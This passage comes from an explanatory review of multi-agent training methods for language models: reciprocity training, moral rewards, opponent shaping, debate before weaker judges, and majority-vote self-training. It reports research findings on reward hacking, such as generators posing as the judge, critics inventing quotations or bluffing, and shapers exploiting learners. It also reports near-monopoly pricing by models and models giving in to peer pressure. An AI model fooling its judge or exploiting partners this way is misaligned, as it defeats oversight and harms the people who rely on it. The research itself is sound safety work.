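| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The agents lost little to greedy players. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of that loss comes in the first round, when the agent cooperates before it knows what its partner will do. In one Trust-and-Split game, the agent claimed more after its partner had been greedy and went back to cooperating once the partner did.

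Telling the original Qwen model to play tit-for-tat, with an explanation of what cooperation means in each game, worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. The training therefore did more than a simple instruction could.

In a harder test, Piche and colleagues checked whether a new learner could find a weakness in an Advantage Alignment agent. They froze the agent and trained another model to maximize its own reward against it, using the same method that had trained a model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. This time, the model learned to cooperate because greedy moves lost it too much reward in later rounds. The reciprocal policy thus changed what a selfish partner learned, although neither the partner's reward nor its training algorithm gave any weight to other agents' rewards.

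The results against cooperators are less attractive, since the agents took more than their share. An agent trained only for its own long-term profit has no reason to spare a partner who never retaliates. Some of the excess comes from failed training runs, because the averages include two of the eight runs in each splitting game that ended in greedy play. If those two agents treated cooperators in Trust-and-Split as the naively trained agents did, the other six averaged about 43 points and left the cooperators about 44, so the six did not exploit cooperators overall. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 points for the six agents and 114 for the cooperators, so some exploitation remains in that game.

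### Obstacles to wider use

The method also does not transfer easily between models. Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B Instruct in Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 updates and produced malformed text. In the failed Qwen runs, the agents' language also drifted until they no longer followed the required format. Tuning the settings for Olmo might have helped, but all successful results so far come from the Qwen-2.5 family.

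The training algorithm also has to know the other agent's advantages. This is easy when a developer trains two copies of an agent in a game with known payoffs. It's harder with another company's agent or a human customer, whose gains the developer would have to estimate from behaviour. Once trained, the agent doesn't need this information and sees only what any other player would see.

### Writing a moral rule into the reward

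A developer can reward cooperation directly instead of hoping that it will be profitable. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025, first released in 2024) with Gemma2-2b, a model of about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw only each player's last move. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0.

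They compared four rewards:

- The *game reward* is the player's own payoff.
- The *utilitarian reward* is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The *deontological reward* punishes the breach of a rule. The player loses 3 points if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0.
- The *combined reward* is the player's own payoff with the same 3-point penalty.

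How each reward values a single move explains most of what the models learned. The table shows how much more the player earns immediately by cooperating than by defecting, which here doesn't depend on the partner's present move:

| Reward | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Combined | +2 | −1 |

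The model trained on the game reward learned to defect, even against a tit-for-tat player with whom steady cooperation would have earned 3 points per round instead of 1. It apparently learned from the immediate payoff rather than from the retaliation. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation whatever the partner has done, and the model trained on it almost always cooperated in later tests. The deontological model learned to obey its rule nearly all the time. The combined reward favours tit-for-tat, but the models trained on it cooperated and defected about equally often, while avoiding defection against cooperators.

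Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. The model became more cooperative, and in later tests it played much like models trained only on the moral reward. Moral training can therefore at least partly reverse a selfish strategy.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to four other games with two moves per player, using new names for the moves. One was the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. The deontological model rarely broke its rule in any of these games. The utilitarian model kept cooperating even in a game where the players do best together by choosing the move that counts as defection. It had learned to cooperate, which maximizes the joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but had not learned to maximize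 joint payoffs in general.

Another check showed that the learning was narrow. When the researchers kept the names of the moves but swapped their meanings, the models did not adjust properly, because what they had learned was partly tied to the words "action1" and "action2". *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that a moral framework generalizes. This objection seems fair because, like the training games, every test game relevant to the claim presented a small table of payoffs and asked for one of two moves.

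The utilitarian reward has a more serious weakness, because it works well if every model receives it but leaves a model defenceless among models that don't. A player that always cooperates earns nothing against one that always defects, while the defector gets 4 points every round. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split were also trained on the sum of both players' points, and they scored 17.5 to the greedy players' 50.6. The deontological rule offers more protection because it allows defection against a defector.

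### Teaching a utility function by example

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) calculated the best choices for two kinds of player in standard economic games, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these choices and the reasoning behind them. The examples concern interaction, but the researchers produced them without having any agents play the games.

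A *homo economicus* player cares only about its own payoff, while a *homo moralis* player also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. In the simplest definition, from the economists Alger and Weibull, *homo moralis* gives weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice and weight 1 − κ to its actual payoff. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. With a cooperating partner, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so the player cooperates when κ is at least one half.

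This training also influenced the models' behaviour in a setting they were not trained on. Lu and colleagues had the models set prices for two competing firms over many rounds. With prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to monopoly prices. The self-interested model charged less, and the moral model charged the least, though still more than the competitive equilibrium price. When the prompts emphasized competition, the self-interested model charged the equilibrium price and the moral model charged well below it.

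Two sellers that cooperate can form a cartel. The original GPT-4o was the most cooperative model in the experimenters' games, and it also set the prices that hurt customers most. Tit-for-tat could make collusion worse, because firms sustain it by punishing rivals that cut prices. Trust-and-Split and the other games that Piche and colleagues used have no third party, so good results in them can't show how a reciprocal agent would treat outsiders.

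### Shaping used for exploitation

An agent that can influence what its partner learns may use that influence for its own gain rather than for mutual benefit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which trains one model, the *shaper*, to profit from the way an opponent learns. Both models started as Gemma2-2b, and each move was a single token.

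A trial consists of five games in a row, each with 20 rounds. The opponent is an ordinary learner that updates its weights after every game. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to maximize its total reward over all five games. It can therefore benefit from giving up reward early on if this causes the opponent to learn behaviour that earns the shaper more in later games. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of every outcome in the trial, which shows how the opponent's behaviour is changing.

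Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma as Tennant and colleagues did. They also tried matching pennies, a zero-sum guessing game, and chicken, in which the player who refuses to swerve wins unless both refuse.

| Average points per round | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
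| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper almost always defected while its opponent almost always cooperated. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by defecting. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it cooperated, but still cooperated enough to keep the opponent cooperating. It then slowly stopped most of its remaining cooperation. One plausible reason the opponent didn't recover is that it had almost stopped defecting, so it gathered little evidence that defecting would score higher.

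Extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's advantage. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes within each game, it still ended up in mutual defection. In chicken, the count seemed to help this learner at first, but the advantage disappeared when its opponent started from a different policy. The shaper won against every initial policy they tried.

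The same method can help both players when their interests coincide. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners usually settled for the safe but poor option of hunting hares alone, whereas a shaper consistently led its opponent to hunt the stag. The researchers also raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6. Both players then cooperated, and the opponent earned 2.86 points per round, close to its payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, in equilibrium the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected.

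A shaper depends on an opponent that keeps learning from their games. Piche and colleagues froze their reciprocal agent before training a profit-seeking model against it, so the model could adapt to the agent but not change it. An agent that keeps training on its interactions with strangers lacks this protection, and Piche and colleagues did not test whether such an agent would stay reciprocal with a partner trained as a shaper.

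## Debate before a weaker judge

A program can compute the payoffs in a card game, a price negotiation or a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't score a legal opinion or a research plan, so developers often use a language model as the judge. A policy trained long enough on a judge's verdicts tends to learn *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting the judge's errors, without doing the intended task better. Debate training adds an opponent that earns more when the judge rejects the policy's answer, which gives it a reason to point out those errors.

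The judge takes no part in the argument and decides who wins. Debate therefore differs from discussions among copies of a model in which the majority answer wins.

### The argument for an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents by self-play on a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer of its choice, which may match the other's. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

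"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would probably have missed both facts if only one agent had answered. The judge also doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the agents have narrowed the choice to one disputed point.

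The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent that gives a false answer can expect its opponent to expose it, so honesty is the better strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

They also explain how a short debate could settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work through. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. The agent must also state how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, and the agent splits it again. After 20 steps, the agents disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

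Irving and colleagues generalize this with a theorem from complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick calculations and examines one answer can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP). If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They call this an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

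The only experiment in *AI safety via debate* used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels, and it recognized 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar didn't have to commit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. A debater should therefore have to state its answer before the argument starts.

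### Early training on short stories

Six years later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the first clear evidence that training language models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used hard multiple-choice questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech, then a second after reading its opponent's first. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, gave a probability for each answer.

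Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters with a modified form of DPO. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward r was the judge's average final confidence in that side. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Here, the training target was the probability that speech 1 is the better one:

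sigmoid(7 · (r₁ − r₂)).

Rewards of 0.70 and 0.50 give a target of 0.80, while 0.51 and 0.50 give 0.52, so a near tie has little effect on the model.

The comparison was a *consultant*, a model trained to argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. It is assigned the wrong answer half the time. This resembles RLHF with a rater who gets no help. Both kinds of training made the models more convincing. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training the consultant did not raise it.

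Debate seems to have helped the judge mainly by showing it a case for each answer, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected much of the benefit to come from refutation. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 68% of single consultancies. Averaging its verdicts on two consultancies, one for each answer, raised accuracy to 72%, and showing the judge both in one transcript raised accuracy to 75%. Debate, in which the speakers could also answer each other, reached 77%. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, worked just as well as two-turn debates.

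Having an opponent changed what the models learned. After DPO, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant began to repeat its quotations. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, an untrained judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so some of their skill was probably tricks that worked on only one judge.

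Debate can easily help in this design, because the judge lacks the story and the debaters can supply it. The design also rewards one side in every debate for defending a false answer, which Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics debates

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test without either feature. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

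The policy plays two roles. As the generator, it reasons in private, then writes a solution for the others to read. As the critic, it sees the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The judge reads all the visible text and decides whether the generator's final answer is correct.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is in effect zero-sum. Having several votes also gives partial credit to a solution that the judge finds doubtful.

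The generator and critic share one set of weights, and about half of each batch trains each role. To train the critic, the program samples several critiques of the same solution, so the solution's quality doesn't affect the comparison between critiques.

The single-player baseline has no critic, so the judge votes on the solution alone, as in ordinary RLAIF. In another run, the reward came from an answer key, which makes it RLVR. In the other runs, Kenton and colleagues used the key only to measure accuracy.

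| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

The two-point gain is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs with different settings and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak.

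### Keeping the judge reliable

Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself. The baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate stayed close to its best level. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop the baseline. The table reports the baseline's peak accuracy, which makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice.

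Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the truth. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and FN the number that it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong answers that it accepts and TN the number that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

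A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose that a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right, both early and late in training, but learns to sound more convincing:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

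The reward has risen by 0.21 although the policy solves no more problems than before. Simple accuracy is a poor substitute for the MCC here, because a judge that accepts 90% of both correct and wrong answers is right 66% of the time in this example but has an MCC of 0.

In the baseline runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the MCC remained stable for much longer and the generator didn't develop these habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

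Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, as in preference data. In this preliminary test, the policy hacked the judge faster than in the single-solution baseline. A second solution gives the judge something to compare with the first, but its writer, unlike a critic, has no incentive to find the first one's mistakes.

In another experiment, they instructed the generator to give wrong final answers. Training with the debate reward overcame the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. But the reward also overrode a good instruction in the standard prompt, which told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end.

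### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques to get these results. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. In a blog post of the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words all kept the game balanced. The researchers think that a debater will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict it. However, the critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

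Even with a limit, the critic often used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a critic that lies, as long as its lies don't make the generator's first answer worse, because they keep only that answer after training.

This is less reassuring when both roles share the same weights, because the released model has also practised bluffing. The habit might stay confined to the critic's role, as some of the dishonesty did when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model as both buyer and seller. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to future work.

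They contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment in which accuracy rose while exploitation of the judge worsened. That experiment also used mathematics problems, reinforcement learning and a judge weaker than the policy. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier dataset, and its private reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. During training, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the four-turn version, the critic spoke last. It learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct and then attack it at the end, when the generator could no longer reply.

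Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one. Training continues to favour correct solutions until the critic's attacks work equally well on both.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to their harder problems, which left the policy room to improve as both generator and critic. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because their own critic came to dominate the game on the harder problems when they set no word limit. The concurrent experiment allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens, several times the longest limit Kenton and colleagues set. The two experiments also used different models and judges, and the concurrent experiment's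 published curves come from a single random seed, so comparing the two can't establish what caused the difference.

Changing the debate rules may help, but it creates new incentives that also need testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives after using reinforcement learning to train language models on prover–estimator debate, a variant designed to stop debaters from winning with arguments too complicated to check.

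### A weaker judge and a third turn

Debate is meant for judges who can't solve the problem themselves. To get closer to that situation, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared showing the judge a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the generator's rebuttal.

The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when it read the rebuttal and least reliable when it read only the solution. The policies' accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge trained using only a critique. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because a single critique already kept it reliable.

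The arguments got worse when the judge was weaker. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator's rebuttals contained accusations and words in capitals. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did after a critique alone. A rebuttal may help simply by giving the judge a reason to doubt the critic, even if neither side argues honestly.

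### Does the critic need training?

If a fixed critic worked as well as one that learns, a developer could avoid much of the difficulty of balancing the game. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports an attempt to measure the two effects separately, without updating any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pair of solution and critique.

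The researchers then imitated training by *best-of-n* selection, in which n random draws compete and the highest-scoring one wins. If a pool of N solutions is ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the probability of selecting the solution with rank k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore simulates more training, and the researchers could raise it separately for solutions and critiques.

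When programming solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, accuracy fell as the scores rose. Adding an unselected critique counteracted this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The main experiment had 28 questions, so a small benefit from a better critic could easily have gone unnoticed.

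Kenton and colleagues did preliminary runs and concluded the opposite. Debate with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline, so they consider it essential to train the critic together with the generator.

Both results could be right. Best-of-n selection works on each question separately, so unlike reinforcement learning, it can't teach a model a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the policy trained with an answer key did much worse on new problems than on practised ones. The gap in reward was far smaller for the policy trained with a judge. Learning to convince a judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems. A fixed critic would have fixed weaknesses too, and a policy could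 find them during a long training run.

### Which judges benefit

A critique improves the reward only if the judge makes good use of it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without training any models. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the first model also defended its solution without a critic.

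They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct solutions and wrong ones. The table also shows how often each model solved the problems by itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Change in judge's macro-F1 with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
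| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. For the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, a simpler prompt reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after seeing the critic's argument and tended to summarize the critic's opinion as evidence. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

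Because both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that needs more pairings. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026 after adding mathematics problems, they describe the dividing line as a minimum level of capability in the judge. A developer choosing a judge would need to know which explanation is right, because if the judge's capability matters most, a better critic won't help a judge below that minimum.

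In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. It could therefore learn to recognize errors, but the judge may have responded too little or too inconsistently for the critic to learn how to explain them.

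Irving and colleagues originally had human judges in mind, and they worried that a person who already believes a false statement might reject any argument against it. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), with 507 participants across five experiments. The participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

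Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single consultant brought no improvement. Among model judges assigned no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain.

Both models were right far more often than the human participants, before and after the debate, so they had fewer mistakes to correct, although the title makes people sound like the better judges. For training, the judge's final accuracy matters as well as its improvement, and a judge who is right 57.6% of the time rewards the wrong side in more than two debates out of five. Weighted voting among several people was right 65.3% of the time. The debating models had not been trained to debate, so the study can't show how well people would resist debaters trained with people as judges.

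### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer. Researchers choose such questions so they can compare the judge's verdicts with the truth, but developers would need debate most where they can't make that comparison. Without an answer key, they can't calculate the judge's MCC. They could still see that the critic wins almost every debate, but they wouldn't know whether the solutions are bad or the critic is cheating. Choosing a word limit would be harder for the same reason.

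In mathematics, two debaters who disagree about a proof can also narrow their dispute to one step, which the judge can in principle check. If they disagree about whether a doctor should tell a patient bad news immediately or wait until the family arrives, they can point out facts the judge had overlooked. The judge still has to decide how much each fact matters, and a persuasive debater can influence that decision without saying anything false. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be much harder for a model judge to separate sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments on such tasks.

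Mathematics may be the harder test in one respect. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A flawed derivation can still end in the right answer, so a judge who finds an error may have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. On a task where the reasoning is also judged, finding the flaw could be enough.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth on these tasks. A developer would train with a small judge and evaluate the results with the stronger model, which takes no part in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can reveal reward hacking. When the small model Qwen3-4B served as the judge without special preparation, its scores for the policy rose quickly, while scores from the larger gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

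But a stronger judge can also be fooled. In the same study, a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a model judges the answers. One of its tactics was to rewrite the user's request as a list of specific requirements that its own answer already met.

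## Dialogues between copies, rewarded for agreement or by a model's rating

Copies of a model can also hold conversations that, unlike a debate before a judge, are not zero-sum. Developers base the reward on whether the copies end up agreeing, or on another model's rating of the result. Neither method requires human raters or an answer key, but developers have to trust the majority or the rating model.

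### The majority's answer as the label

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., ICLR 2026) introduced Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Three copies of a small model answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the other two responses and answers again. The most common final answer becomes the label. Final responses that match it count as good and the others count as bad, even when the majority is wrong.

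Samanta and colleagues tried four ways of training on these debates:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates the good responses.
- GRPO has the model write new responses and gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the stored majority answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- DPO pairs every good response with every bad one from the same debate.
- KTO, a relative of DPO, learns from good and bad responses without pairing them.

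A unanimous debate has no dissenting response to use as the rejected one, so it yields no preference pairs for DPO. All the pairs come from questions on which the copies still disagreed after reading each other's responses, and the majority is probably least reliable on those questions.

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the copies already have. Suppose each of three copies is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong copies give the same wrong answer. The majority is then right with probability

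3p² − 2p³,

which is 65% when p is 60% but only 35% when p is 40%. Wrong answers to maths problems often differ, so two independent copies would seldom agree on the same mistake. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, and reading each other's reasoning makes their answers less independent still.

The researchers trained four small models on 1,500 questions from each dataset. The table shows the models' accuracy on MATH, a set of high-school problems, before and after training with DPO.

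| Model | One answer, before | One answer, after | Vote after debate, before | Vote after debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 7.7% | 23.5% | 32.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3B | 27.9% | 40.7% | 37.8% | 51.9% |
| Phi-4B | 34.6% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-8B | 22.9% | 46.0% | 32.8% | 59.7% |

Imitating the good responses helped much less, raising Llama-8B's vote after debate to 34.1%, compared with 45.9% for GRPO and 53.9% for KTO. For Phi-4B, however, GRPO helped most on this dataset.

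Training also made the models more consistent. The share of a model's sampled answers that matched its own most common answer rose by up to 27.6 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This is valuable only if the most common answer is right, because a model can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake.

To test whether the discussion mattered, Samanta and colleagues also ran DPO on the first round's votes, cast before the copies had read each other's responses. This raised Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH by 3.7 points, compared with 17.1 points from training on the full debate. Training on the debate did better for all four models on both MATH and GSM8K, but its labels were based on six responses per question instead of three, so some of the advantage may come from the extra responses.

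Replacing the majority's answers with the correct ones made little difference. With DPO, Llama-8B got 46.4% of the MATH questions right after training on the majority's answers and 45.1% after training on the correct ones. Samanta and colleagues take this as a sign that consensus can substitute for outside supervision.

It could also mean that much of the training taught something that doesn't depend on correct labels, such as finishing within the length limit. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the untrained models often ran out of space before giving an answer. An unfinished response matches neither the majority's answer nor the true one, so training on either kind of label discourages it.

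Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted in tests without the limit, and they attribute most of them to better reasoning. One of their headline results still looks weak. Qwen-2B gained 16.3 points on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, rising from 0.5% to 16.8%, but guessing would score 25%.

### When the copies agree on a mistake

In one debate before training, the copies were asked how far a car can travel on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to cover 100 miles. One copy correctly answered 300 miles. The other two answered 48, so 48 became the consensus. DPO on this debate would make the mistaken reasoning more likely and the correct reasoning less likely.

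A discussion can also create a wrong majority. Another question asked when two travellers should leave home for an 8 pm flight if they must check in two hours early and need an hour to get there. The copies first answered 5 pm (the correct answer), 7 pm and 9 pm. After reading the others, the copy that had said 7 pm switched to 9 pm, although it had correctly worked out that the travellers needed to arrive by 6 pm.

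Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, measured how readily a model gives up an answer it knows. They used 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and confidently by itself. They then showed it arguments from three other models, which they had instructed to defend the same wrong answer. The share of questions on which it switched depended heavily on the presentation:

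| How the wrong answer reached the model | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed perspectives | 36% |
| A user insisting on it, without other models | 44% |
| Three unnamed perspectives and a line stating that all three agree | 81% |
| Three named models, in messages marked as the model's own | 98% |

Models with only pre-training gave in at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, although researchers often blame this tendency on RLHF, which can reward a model for agreeing with people.

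MACA most resembles the first row of the table, because its prompt lists the other copies' solutions as advice without announcing a consensus, and no copy is instructed to mislead the others. The higher rates therefore probably don't apply to it. One peer arguing for the right answer reduced switching by 54 to 73 percentage points. This finding is more relevant to MACA because, in a group of three, a copy that is right while the other two share a mistake has no such peer.

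Reading the other responses usually made the trained models more accurate overall. After DPO, Llama-8B's average accuracy on MATH rose from 46.4% in the first round to 57.8% in the second, but Phi-4B's fell from 36.3% to 34.7%. These averages include both copies that corrected a mistake and copies that abandoned a right answer. Training on the majority's verdict rewards either change if it leads to the majority's answer.

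A team of agents also makes more calls to the model than a single agent does. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two after giving each the same number of calls for improving its prompts. The team consisted of a planner, an executor and a critic, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. It completed 76.9% of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, while the single agent completed 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per task.

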